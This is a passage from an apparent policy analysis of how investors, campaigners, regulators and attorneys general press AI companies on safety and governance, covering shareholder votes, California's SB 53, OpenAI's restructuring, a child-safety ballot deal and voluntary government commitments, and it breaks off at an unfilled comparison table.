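Investors usually start with private dialogue. If that fails, a shareholder can file a proposal, a request that the company puts on the ballot at its annual meeting. In the United States, someone who had held $2,000 of a company's stock for three years could file one for the 2026 meetings. The deadline usually falls about four months before the company sends out its ballot, so the two sides have time to negotiate. For example, an investor who wanted a separate report on how a company chooses its training data might withdraw the proposal if the company promised to cover the subject in an existing report. If the two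 sides can't agree, shareholders vote, though even a majority vote is usually only advice to the board.

Withdrawn proposals never go to a vote, so the vote results that companies publish cover only the requests that investors and companies failed to settle. Those results probably understate how often investors succeed, while the visible cases involving other critics probably overstate how often those critics do.

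Filing a proposal usually gets an investor a public answer. In 2026 Alphabet, Google's parent company, faced ten shareholder proposals, and its board gave a reason for opposing each one. One proposal requested a report on Alphabet's use of data in AI, and the board answered that its governance frameworks already provided comprehensive oversight. Amazon (2026) opposed a request for more reporting on its data centres partly because it already published regular updates on its climate goals. These answers don't reveal much, but Cognition never answered The Midas Project's emails.

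Shareholders can also vote against directors. In May 2022 several public pension funds campaigned against Amazon directors over the company's treatment of its workforce. The New York City Comptroller's *Amazon Shareholders Vote 27% of Outside Shares Against Key Board Director* (2022) estimated that outside investors voted 27 percent of their shares against one of the directors, Judith McGrath.

Finally, an investor can sell its shares, but a small investor's sale barely affects the share price and ends the investor's right to file proposals. Funds that track a stock index generally can't sell a company's shares just because of its conduct.

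### How often private dialogue succeeds

Nobody has a full count of the private requests that critics have made to AI companies, but researchers have obtained a nearly full record of one large investor's requests to companies. *Active Ownership* (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2012) studies an asset manager's internal log of its attempts to change companies' behaviour. The log includes letters, emails, phone calls and meetings with senior managers, and it records failures as well as successes.

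The log covered 2,152 "engagement sequences" at 613 American companies between 1999 and 2009. A sequence is a series of contacts with one company about one issue. It counted as a success if the asset manager recorded a "milestone", meaning an improvement in the company's practices. Eighteen percent of sequences succeeded, and a success typically took about a year. *Active Ownership* (Karakaş, 2015) summarises the final version of the study and gives separate success rates of 24 percent for corporate governance and 13 percent for environmental and social issues.

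Other investors have done much better. Dimson and colleagues cite success rates of 56 percent for activist pension funds and of 40.6 and 60 percent in two studies of hedge funds. They suggest that the asset manager they studied did worse because it was less aggressive and often wanted changes that would cost the company money and benefit somebody else. Their counting method may also have lowered the rate, because some sequences may have contained only warnings about an issue, with no request for a specific change, and some conversations were still going on when the data ended in 2009.

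Carleton, Nelson and Weisbach (1998) found a far higher rate for TIAA-CREF, a large American pension investor. Its correspondence with companies showed that it nearly always reached an agreement, usually without a shareholder vote. But these agreements concerned governance issues such as confidential voting and board diversity, where changes place little burden on a company, and TIAA-CREF approached only a few dozen companies. McCahery, Sautner and Starks (2016) surveyed institutional investors and found that most had held private discussions with managers, but this finding doesn't show how often such discussions work.

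An AI safety request usually resembles environmental and social requests, because the company bears the cost and outsiders get much of the benefit. The 13 percent success rate is therefore probably a better guide than the 24 percent rate, though neither comes from AI companies. Requests about human rights succeeded less than 10 percent of the time.

Even these figures don't show that the asset manager caused the changes. Nearly half of its engagements came within a week after public news about the company. In one case, Greenpeace had already demanded that a well-known technology firm become more environmentally friendly. The asset manager contacted the firm three times and recorded a milestone after the firm announced a recycling plan. The asset manager may have helped, but Greenpeace could also claim credit for the plan.

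The asset manager owned an average of 0.1 percent of each company, and the size of its stake did not predict whether it succeeded. Success was more likely when the company had a reputation to protect and when the asset manager worked with other investors or interested groups. Votes don't seem to have been the main source of the asset manager's influence, which is encouraging for critics who own no shares. But the asset manager was one of the world's 100 largest investment firms, so executives had reasons to talk to it that they wouldn't have for a small campaign group.

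Karakaş also reports that companies' shares gained 7.1 percent, relative to those of similarly sized companies, in the year after a successful engagement began. There was no such gain after failed engagements. The changes may have made the companies more valuable, or companies may have agreed mainly to changes that were going to pay off anyway. Either way, an investor can more easily argue for a safeguard that also protects profits than for delaying a lucrative model.

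### Trillium's request to Alphabet

Trillium Asset Management, an American investment firm, raised whistleblowing at Alphabet years before AIWI began its campaign. The resolution in Trillium's *Alphabet* (2021) urged the board to oversee an outside review of how well the company's whistleblower policies protected human rights, and to publish a report on it. Among other controversies, Trillium cited allegations by the National Labor Relations Board that Google had illegally fired and spied on employees who were organising, and Google's December 2020 dismissal of Timnit Gebru, who co-led its Ethical AI team.

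AIWI later treated publishing the policy as the minimum and publishing evidence that it worked as the next step. Trillium skipped the first step and asked for the evidence. Outsiders would have learned more from it than from the policy alone, but publishing it would have taken the company more time and might have embarrassed it. The reference to human rights also made the request narrower, because a reviewer might have ignored reports about technical dangers.

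Coulter reports in *An Alphabet shareholder demanded better whistleblower protections for Google employees* that Trillium owned about $140 million of Alphabet stock, a tiny part of a company worth more than $1 trillion. An earlier version of its whistleblower proposal, in Trillium Asset Management's *Alphabet, Inc* (2020), won 4.92 percent of the vote, and support rose to 10.38 percent in 2021. Gebru's dismissal came between the two votes and may have persuaded some investors, though Trillium also had another year to make its case.

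Both proposals failed, and Google DeepMind had still not published a full whistleblowing policy in January 2026. But the effort helped a later critic, AIWI, which cited it as evidence that investors wanted better policies and quoted Trillium's Jonas Kron: "Whistleblowers protect investors, not management."

### Founders' extra votes

Trillium's 10.38 percent of the vote looks weaker than it was, because Alphabet's founders have a much larger share of the votes than of the company. According to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings, Class A shares carry one vote each, Class B shares carry ten, and Class C shares carry none. Class B made up 6.9 percent of all shares but 58.9 percent of the votes, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together controlled 52.7 percent of the votes.

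Alphabet doesn't publish results by class. The analysis estimates outside support by assuming that all Class B holders voted with the board, then removing their votes:

outside support = votes in favour ÷ (all votes cast − Class B votes)

In June 2026 shareholders cast 12.37 billion votes on each proposal. Up to 8.36 billion came from Class B shares, leaving about 4.01 billion for everyone else. Without Class B support, a proposal backed by every outside investor who voted would have won only about 32 percent. A proposal to give every share one vote came close to that limit, winning 31.1 percent of all votes cast and an estimated 95.9 percent of outside votes.

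Similarly, a 2022 proposal about disclosing Alphabet's algorithms won 19 percent of the vote overall but 56 percent among outside shareholders, according to Trillium Asset Management. If the ratio was the same in 2021, about 30 percent of outside votes supported the whistleblowing review.

These estimates may be slightly too high. If some Class B holders supported a proposal or didn't vote, actual outside support was lower.

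### How investors voted on AI

The table gives recent voting results for shareholder proposals about AI. The outside figures for Meta exclude Class B votes, most of which belong to Mark Zuckerberg. The Amazon figures exclude the founders' shares.

| Meeting | What the proposal requested | All votes | Outside votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, 2026 | A report on oversight of data used in AI | 12.2% | 37.6% |
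| Alphabet, 2026 | A report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | AI oversight as a written duty of the board's audit committee | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | A report on water use in AI development | 1.5% | 4.6% |
| Meta, 2026 | A report on oversight of data used in AI | 10.1% | 33% |
| Meta, 2026 | A data protection assessment of its AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21% |
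| Amazon, 2025 | A report on meeting climate goals as AI data centres grow | 19.9% | 23.2% |
| Amazon, 2025 | An outside assessment of the board's oversight of AI and human rights | About 10% | 11.8% |

The Meta percentages are calculated from the vote counts published by Meta (2026), and the outside figures are close to those in *Meta AGM Results*. The outside figures for Amazon come from *Amazon 2025 shareholder proposals* (2025) by ICCR, a coalition of mostly religious investors, and the 19.9 percent comes from GeekWire (2025). The "about 10%" is estimated from the ratio between the two figures for Amazon's other proposals.

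Support for the data proposals barely changed between 2025 and 2026, staying at about 12 percent at Alphabet and about 10 percent at Meta. The 2025 figures come from two reports by the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), an international investor network: *Report on AI data usage oversight at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* and *Report on AI data usage oversight at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. Another 2025 proposal, which asked Alphabet for an independent assessment of how its AI-driven advertising affected human rights, received slightly more support, at 14.29 percent, according to PRI.

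The founders' votes guaranteed that the proposals at Alphabet and Meta would fail, but most outside investors also voted against them, so critics can't claim, as supporters of equal voting rights can, that founders overruled nearly everyone else. The outcome was no better at Amazon, where founders have much less control. Microsoft and Apple give each ordinary share one vote, so investors could win a vote there if enough of them agreed.

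Part of the problem may be that investors have become less willing to support environmental and social proposals of any kind. GeekWire reports that support for a proposal on Amazon's plastic packaging fell from 49 percent in 2022 to 13.5 percent in 2025, and support for one on warehouse conditions from 44 to 22 percent. The data-centre proposal looks fairly successful by comparison.

The proposals came from groups with very different politics. Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Rejects Studying AI Risk on Human Rights, Free Speech* (2025) lists the sponsors of three AI proposals at Alphabet that year as the National Legal and Policy Center, Inspire Investing and the Shareholder Association for Research & Education. The first two are conservative groups that also filed AI proposals in 2026, while the third represented the pension plan of the United Church of Canada. All three wanted Alphabet to explain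 more about its AI, but for different reasons.

None of the proposals in the table asked a company to test models for dangerous capabilities, protect model weights or keep the promises in its safety framework. The votes are therefore weak evidence of how much support a proposal on catastrophic risk would get. A request tied to a promise the company had already made might win more support, since the sponsor could present it as a question of whether managers keep their word.

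Investors also want more detailed voting results. The ballot listed by Meta (2025) included a request to publish results by share class, alongside requests on AI data use and deepfakes in child exploitation. PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* describes a similar proposal for 2026. It won about 20 percent of all votes and an estimated 65 percent of outside votes. If Meta had agreed, critics could have cited official figures for outside support.

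It is hard to find a change in AI oversight that one of these proposals clearly caused. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* gives partial credit to the proposal on the audit committee, because Alphabet had created a separate Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025 and cited it when opposing the request. But Alphabet had already agreed to create such a committee when it settled a shareholder lawsuit over alleged breaches of competition law, and the committee met only once in 2025. Investors seem to have influenced the board's structure, but the lawsuit explains the change better than the AI proposal does.

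### Leaving proposals off the ballot

A shareholder can use the threat of a vote only if the company has to hold one. Companies that wanted to leave a proposal off the ballot used to ask Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) staff whether they would object. Amazon tried to keep the data-centre proposal off its 2025 ballot and failed.

In February 2025 the SEC's staff made it easier for companies to exclude shareholder proposals on social issues that had little to do with their business. That November the staff announced that, for the coming season, they would stop ruling on most requests to exclude proposals. A company that believed it had good legal grounds could leave a proposal out after notifying the SEC. An investor who disagreed could sue, which costs far more than writing to the SEC's staff.

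Amazon's ballot had 14 shareholder proposals in 2024, according to GeekWire's *Amazon shareholder proposals on warehouse and union issues lead voting*, and eight in 2025, according to GeekWire. Boardroom Alpha's *Amazon Com Inc* (2026) lists four for 2026, one of which again concerned data centres and climate commitments. Quartr's *Amazon (AMZN) AGM 2026 summary* (2026) also mentions a proposal on worker input on AI, which isn't among the four and may have come from the floor of the meeting. No shareholder proposal passed.

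The November 2025 change can't explain the whole decline, because the number had already fallen at that year's meeting months earlier. The February change may have contributed to that first fall, and investors may also have filed fewer proposals as support dropped. But Amazon excluded some proposals in 2026. PRI's *Amazon Vote on Directors (Patricia Stonesifer)* (2026) describes a campaign by SOC Investment Group, Oxfam America and others against four directors, including the AI researcher Andrew Ng, over the decision to exclude new proposals without the proponents' agreement. The investors also complained that the board had failed to engage meaningfully with them.

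Replacing a director is a much bigger step than requesting a report, and many investors who would support the request won't vote against the director. The campaign shows what investors can still do when a company refuses both to negotiate and to hold a vote. It also suggests that the change will weaken private dialogue, because an investor who can no longer count on getting a proposal onto the ballot has less to offer in return for a promise.

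Alphabet's ballot shrank much less, from 12 printed shareholder proposals in 2025 to 10 in 2026. Companies had the same new freedom to exclude proposals but used it to different extents. A company whose founders control the result may see little need to exclude a proposal, since the founders can vote it down.

### What a stock-market listing would change

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had listed its shares when Alphabet, Meta and Amazon held their 2026 meetings, so members of the public couldn't file proposals at either developer. They could at most question listed companies that had invested in the two, such as Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft. These investors have considerable influence, but they also earn money when the developers sell more AI.

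If an AI developer went public, campaigners could buy shares and file shareholder proposals. Under the rules for the 2026 meetings, an investor with $25,000 of stock had to hold it for one year before filing, and an investor with $2,000 had to hold it for three. The Midas Project had about $50,000 in the bank in late 2024, so the one-year option would have tied up half its money. A listed developer would also have to publish audited accounts and describe its main risks to investors, who could sue if it misled them. Critics could compare those descriptions with what the company had told them in private.

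Outside shareholders might still have little control over who runs the company. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust helps choose its directors, and OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints OpenAI's board. If those arrangements stayed in place after a listing, a campaign against a director would face much the same difficulty as one at Alphabet. But at these companies the people with the deciding votes would have a duty to a public mission, so critics might do better to approach them than to appeal to other shareholders.

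Anthropic and OpenAI are also public benefit corporations, a legal form that requires directors to balance profit against a stated public benefit. Delaware law lets shareholders of a listed company sue to enforce that duty if together they own at least 2 percent of its shares or $20 million worth, whichever is less. Trillium's Alphabet holding would have met that threshold. A small campaign group would need to find investors to join it, and a court might give directors wide freedom in striking that balance.

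A listing could also make some safety requests harder to win. Shareholders who paid a high price for their shares would want the company to keep growing, and they could punish it for delaying a model by selling. A critic might persuade them to support better security, since theft of model weights would hurt them too. It would be harder to persuade them to give up a profitable release to reduce a danger that falls mostly on other people.

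## Regulators, prosecutors and ballot measures compared with private engagement

Trillium's proposal could at most have advised Alphabet's board. A legislature can order a company to do what investors can only recommend, and a state attorney general can sometimes delay a company's plans until it agrees to conditions. Officials also bargain with companies in private, but with legal powers that campaigners lack.

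### One demand by three routes

Critics have sought better whistleblowing policies through shareholder votes, requests to companies and legislation. In 2020 and 2021, Trillium asked Alphabet's shareholders to support an outside review and lost both votes. AIWI publicly asked six developers for their policies in July 2025, and Anthropic published part of its own that December. California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*.

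The text of the law, in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. The main whistleblowing duties are:

- No frontier developer may punish a covered employee for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager, or use a contract to prevent such a report.
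- Every frontier developer must tell covered employees about these rights.
- A large developer must let covered employees report anonymously, and must update them monthly on its investigation and what it has done.
- A large developer must share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, except with anyone a report accuses.

These protections cover only some employees and some dangers. A covered employee is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who discovers a danger while building a product may not qualify. The danger must also be catastrophic, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of a listed kind. Other employees can still report breaches of the Act under an older California whistleblower law. In *California's New AI Law Misses the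 Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) called the secure channel and the notices a step forward, although her title shows she thought the law's protections fell short.

SB 53 doesn't require companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, which was AIWI's first request. Starting in 2027, it requires the attorney general to publish an annual report on the whistleblower reports his office has reviewed. The figures will be anonymous and combined, so readers won't be able to compare companies as they could with the statistics AIWI wants each developer to release.

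SB 53's advantage is that employees can enforce it, whereas AIWI had warned that staff might be unable to sue over a broken promise in a company policy. An employee who sues under the law must show that the protected report contributed to the company's action against them. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway. A court can temporarily halt the retaliation and award lawyers' fees to an employee who wins.

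The attorney general can also seek up to $1 million for each violation when a large developer fails to publish a required document, makes a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, hides a critical incident or breaks its own safety framework. Even for the smallest company in that category, $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue. The publicity of a lawsuit would probably worry a company more than the fine. The penalty clause doesn't list the whistleblowing duties, and enforcing them depends mainly on employees' willingness to sue.

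SB 53 may also help critics who work in private. Its ban on misleading statements is not limited to published documents, so it could plausibly cover a large developer's answer to a critic's letter about its safety framework. That would give critics more reason to trust a written answer, but it would also make lawyers more reluctant to send one. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

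### Separating the law's effects from the campaign's

California legislators had been considering SB 53 since January 2025, more than six months before AIWI launched its campaign, so the campaign can't have prompted the bill. Anthropic published its policy in the month before the law took effect, and OpenAI announced its revised policy on 12 January, less than two weeks afterwards. Those dates suggest the law mattered, but AIWI's campaign and the Future of Life Institute's survey also fell within the preceding six months, so comparing the changes with the law's requirements is more informative than comparing dates.

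| Change | Did SB 53 require it? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic published its policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | No. The law requires a reporting channel but not a public policy. | AIWI's campaign, the institute's survey or the EU's code of practice |
| OpenAI set a normal limit of 30 days for updates on misconduct reports | Partly. Covered employees must get monthly updates on the reports the law protects. | The law |
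| OpenAI let staff raise any good-faith concern that its technology could cause harm | No. The law covers only catastrophic dangers and breaches of the Act. | AIWI's advice or OpenAI's own plans |

The second row needs a qualification. OpenAI's published policy sets no deadline for AI safety concerns, although the law requires monthly updates on some of them. OpenAI may meet that requirement through internal rules, in which case outsiders can't tell from the published policy how much the law changed.

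SB 53 is a less likely explanation for Anthropic's decision to publish its policy, because the policy doesn't cover breaches of the separate framework Anthropic uses to comply with that law. Still, publication may have been easier because Anthropic had to organise a reporting channel anyway.

Google DeepMind and Meta faced the same campaign and presumably the same law, and neither had published a full policy by January 2026. So even together, the two pressures were not enough to make every company publish. The law probably explains most of the new procedures that it requires, and voluntary pressure probably explains more of the publication than the law does. Separating their effects further would require dated drafts from the companies.

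### OpenAI and the two attorneys general

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed having a public benefit corporation run its business. The non-profit that controlled OpenAI would lose that control and concentrate on charitable work in areas such as health care and education. Critics could object but had no power to approve or reject the plan.

State attorneys general supervise charities. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a non-profit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, began reviewing OpenAI's recapitalization plan on 9 October 2024, after news of it emerged. She hired outside lawyers and an investment bank, and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta.

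The two officials also had unusually strong leverage. Half of a $40 billion investment from SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, depended partly on the restructuring, according to *OpenAI completed restructuring, freeing it to go public*. In the earlier model of when companies give in, the harm h was around $20 billion. The officials could threaten this harm without first winning over the public, though they might have had to persuade a judge.

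Outside groups tried to influence the officials, and OpenAI defended itself to the same officials. In a May 2025 letter to Bonta, OpenAI (2025) argued that many of the legal arguments in a petition against the plan would "collapse" under a fair account of the facts, and mentioned detailed discussions with his office. The same month, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would keep control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice attributes this change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general.

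The coalition Not For Private Gain set out its objections in a letter on 12 May. It wanted OpenAI's charitable mission to keep priority over profit, and the non-profit to govern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most human work, if OpenAI ever built it. The coalition's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) later compared the final deal with the old structure and the original plan.

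| | Before the restructuring | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| What does the non-profit control? | Management of the business | Nothing | Safety and security decisions, and the appointment of directors |
| Does the non-profit govern AGI? | Yes | No | No |
| Does OpenAI promise to stop competing with, and help, a safety-conscious rival that is close to AGI? | Yes | Not by default | Yes, but not in the company's founding certificate |
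| What is the non-profit's financial stake? | About 2 percent, plus all profits above a cap | Roughly 9 to 19 percent | 26 percent, plus a right to more shares if the value rises tenfold |

The coalition called the outcome a substantial improvement on the original plan but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. It most valued the power of the non-profit's Safety and Security Committee to halt a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair can't sit on the company's board, but when the deal closed, nearly all the non-profit's other directors also sat on it, so they would have to oversee decisions they had helped to make. The coalition also worried that the promise of extra shares would tempt the non-profit to favour speed over caution. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported similar doubts among experts and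 advocates.

California Attorney General Bonta's *Memorandum of Understanding* with OpenAI (2025) requires the company's senior executives to be available to meet his office every quarter. OpenAI's non-profit must also give 21 days' notice before agreeing to certain changes, such as a new mission for the company. A San Francisco court would settle any dispute, and neither side can end the agreement alone. One clause rules out any other understandings, "oral or otherwise". Dario Amodei's early supporters had no written agreement like this when they disagreed about what he had told them.

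Only the parties have rights under the agreement, so a campaigner who thinks OpenAI has broken it can complain to Bonta but can't sue under it. Campaigners also can't attend the quarterly meetings, and a September 2024 document that apparently defines the safety committee's powers is not public. The officials also had their own priorities. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's pledge to stay in California helped clear path*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, privately assured Bonta that the company would stay and grow in the state. The agreement includes a promise to keep both headquarters there, which helps California's tax revenue but does little for safety.

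The coalition's share of the credit is hard to determine. Jennings began her review seven months before the coalition's May letter, and OpenAI had already given up its plan to end the non-profit's control. But critics had been fighting the plan since 2024, and their arguments may have influenced what the officials demanded. One of the coalition's concerns was OpenAI's charter, which contains the promise to help a rival, and a lawyer in Jennings's office called it "one of the key concessions that we got".

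### A deal over rival ballot measures

California also lets campaigners propose laws directly to voters. Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, co-sponsored a bill on children's use of chatbots that OpenAI's lobbyists opposed and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in October 2025, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. The group then proposed a ballot measure with similar protections.

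In December, OpenAI filed a ballot measure that competed with Common Sense Media's and largely repeated existing law. If voters passed both, the one with more "yes" votes would prevail. In Jefferson Public Radio's *OpenAI, childrens’ advocates join forces on California initiative to protect kids* (2026), critics called OpenAI's move manipulative and said it was meant to block stronger rules. The filing also gave Common Sense Media a reason to settle, since a well-funded rival measure could have confused voters or beaten its own.

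On 9 January 2026 the two sides announced a joint measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026), which wrote it, called it the most comprehensive youth AI safety effort in the country. It would have required chatbot developers to estimate users' ages, protect those they judged to be under 18, undergo independent audits for risks to children and report those risks to the state attorney general. It would also have banned advertising aimed at children and simulated romantic relationships with them. In return, Common Sense Media dropped its proposals to ban smartphones in schools and to ban minors from using chatbots capable of sexually explicit talk.

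Other child-safety groups objected to both the terms and the talks. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* reports that John Bennett, of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, was alarmed that Common Sense Media had negotiated alone. The groups had previously lobbied together for strong laws. His group and Tech Oversight California warned legislators that the measure defined "severe harms" too narrowly and would protect companies from liability for damage to children's mental health.

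Bennett also pointed out that legislators would need a two-thirds majority to change the measure if voters passed it. That could protect weak rules as well as strong ones. Jefferson Public Radio described the measure as a constitutional amendment, but Ballotpedia's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media announce joint California ballot initiative* said it would amend ordinary state law. Ballotpedia was probably right, because the measure needed 546,651 signatures, the number California then required for a statute.

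In March, the digital rights group EPIC (2026) joined a coalition that asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure. It objected that the measure would limit families' ability to sue and let companies write the rules for harms they had caused. By then at least seven families had sued OpenAI over teenagers' suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations.

The legislature passed its own rules instead of leaving the subject to voters. On 10 September Newsom signed Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, a teenager whose parents allege that ChatGPT coached him before his suicide. Forlini (2026) reported in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* that OpenAI negotiated with the bill's authors, sometimes heatedly, and then supported the result. An OpenAI spokesperson told her that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were "equally involved". Anthropic won an exemption because it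 doesn't allow users under 18.

Adam's Law makes companies liable if they don't take reasonable measures against several kinds of harm, including emotional manipulation and damage to users' mental health. Critics had found the ballot measure weakest in this area. Common Sense Media had said its protections could become law through either the voters or the legislature, so it could reasonably present the result as progress. The January deal may have helped turn OpenAI from an opponent into a supporter, but the lawsuits, the rival groups' criticism and a wider change in OpenAI's approach to state laws could also explain much of the shift.

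### Whether companies kept their promises to governments

A government can also ask for promises without passing a law. Wang and colleagues did the most systematic test of the 2023 White House commitments. They divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for evidence that each of the 16 signatories had met them by the end of 2024. The average score was 54 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent, though Apple had signed much later than the others. The average for protecting model weights was 17 percent.

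A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, because Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had published, and just one of the eight promises was about public reporting. Some signatories mostly don't develop their own models, so they had few weights to protect. The researchers also couldn't tell whether the companies would have done the same things without the commitments.

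The White House promises left companies room to do little. The first seven signatories' promises covered only models more powerful than any already released. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the commitments began, Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch said most companies technically met most promises but often carried them out weakly. For example, companies had agreed to encourage outsiders to report faults, but several set up reward schemes that excluded important problems with their models. Political support can also change. FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* quoted a Brookings Institution scholar who expected companies to face less federal pressure under President Trump.

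The Midas Project applied a similar test to the promises made in Seoul in 2024. Its Seoul Tracker graded the signatories on whether they had published a safety framework on time and how well it matched the commitments. These promises were easier to check because they specified a document and a deadline. Like other scorecards, the tracker mainly shows what companies have written.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 put more emphasis on checking. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to four layers of control, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes:

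1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the work and receives the auditors' reports.

The accord is voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding". WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) notes that the companies already did, or had already promised, some of what it contains. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, had both promised to embed outside evaluators before they signed, so a new auditor at either company would not necessarily be a result of the accord.

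At first the accord had no detailed timetable. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials met the companies on 3 December and announced dates. By 31 December 2026 each company was to form an internal team and hire an external auditor. By 31 January 2027 it was to have minimum standards for its internal controls and would "aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee to review its compliance.

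These dates make the promises easier to check, although the auditors would start work before the minimum standards were due. Under the announced terms, the auditors would report their findings to the company's own board, with no mention of publication. Outsiders could therefore confirm that a company had hired an auditor but might not learn whether the auditor had found anything wrong. A critic could usefully ask each company, in private or in public, to publish at least a summary.

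### Governments negotiate in private too

Officials can be as secretive as companies. In June 2026 Trump signed an order on government reviews of advanced models before their release. Under an earlier draft, the government would have asked for 90 days of access, but the final order reduced this to about a month, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) cites a consultant who said Trump had delayed signing the stricter version after the industry objected. If he was right, companies used private access to officials to weaken the order before Trump signed it.

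In August the administration showed its framework for the reviews to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies but decided not to publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the public didn't know which models the framework covered or who would get early access to them. Smaller developers feared that the leading companies were shaping the rules in their own favour. In SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules". Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing the tests for dangerous hacking skills could help people evade them, but that doesn't explain why the public can't know which kinds of model the government reviews.

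SB 53 also keeps some information from the public. Large developers must send California's emergency services office summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, but these summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. Officials may learn things from them that no campaigner could get by asking a developer, and campaigners may never find out how the officials responded.

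The EU's AI Act combines private talks with stronger powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and order a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

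The Commission's AI Office may hold what the Act calls a structured dialogue with a developer before ordering it to act. If, during those talks, the developer of one of the most powerful models offers to reduce a risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding. A campaigner who won the same offer in a private meeting would have to rely on the company's word.

American states have gone less far on audits. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors and how involved those assessors were, but it doesn't clearly require developers to hire any. SB 1119, which appears to be Adam's Law, requires independent audits of chatbots, but only for child safety, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026). For catastrophic risks, the external audits in the White House accord are therefore broader than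 California's requirements, but they have no direct legal force.

### When a concession prevents a law

A critic who wins a voluntary promise may make a law less likely. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Georgy Egorov and Bård Harstad, 2017) models this problem with an activist who can boycott a company, a regulator who can impose rules and a company that can regulate itself to avoid either. In the model, without an active regulator, the company acts to prevent or end a boycott, so the activist benefits from private pressure and the company loses.

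The result reverses when a regulator is ready to act. The company then regulates itself to prevent official rules, and private politics helps the company and harms the activist. The regulator saves the cost of making rules if the company acts voluntarily, so it has a reason to wait, which delays any improvement.

Their model mainly explains how self-regulation replaces a law. A simple addition shows how it can also prepare for one. Suppose a legislature acts when

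b > k

where b is the harm a law would still prevent and k is the political and administrative cost of passing it. A voluntary promise lowers b, because the company has already dealt with part of the problem. It may also lower k, because it shows legislators that the safeguard is practical and makes it harder for companies to claim otherwise.

For example, suppose b is 10 and k is 12, so the legislature does nothing. If most companies adopted a safeguard but a few refused, b might fall to 7 and k to 5, and the legislature would act. If every company adopted it and kept its word, b might fall to 2, and a law would no longer seem worthwhile.

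SB 53 fits the first outcome. Legislators noted in the text of the law that major developers had already made safety frameworks standard practice but that some did not report enough about them. The law required large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Legislators modeled this rule on the developers' voluntary promises and made it compulsory because those promises had produced uneven results.

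OpenAI's first ballot measure looks more like an attempt to produce the second outcome, since it offered voters rules that companies already had to follow. The joint measure would also have raised k for later laws on the same subject by requiring a two-thirds vote for changes. The White House accord could lead to either outcome. It states that turning the promises into law over time may make sense, but Trump prefers self-policing, and a company could cite the accord as a reason to wait.

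A critic can reduce the risk by refusing to trade silence about legislation for a company's promise. It also helps to ask for promises that legislators could apply to every company, and for the company to publish their text and provide evidence that outsiders can check. Secret promises are especially risky for a critic who wants a law, because a company can describe them to officials as proof that it has solved the problem.

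### The routes side by side

| Route | Speed | Scope | Enforceability | Publicity | Cost to the critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
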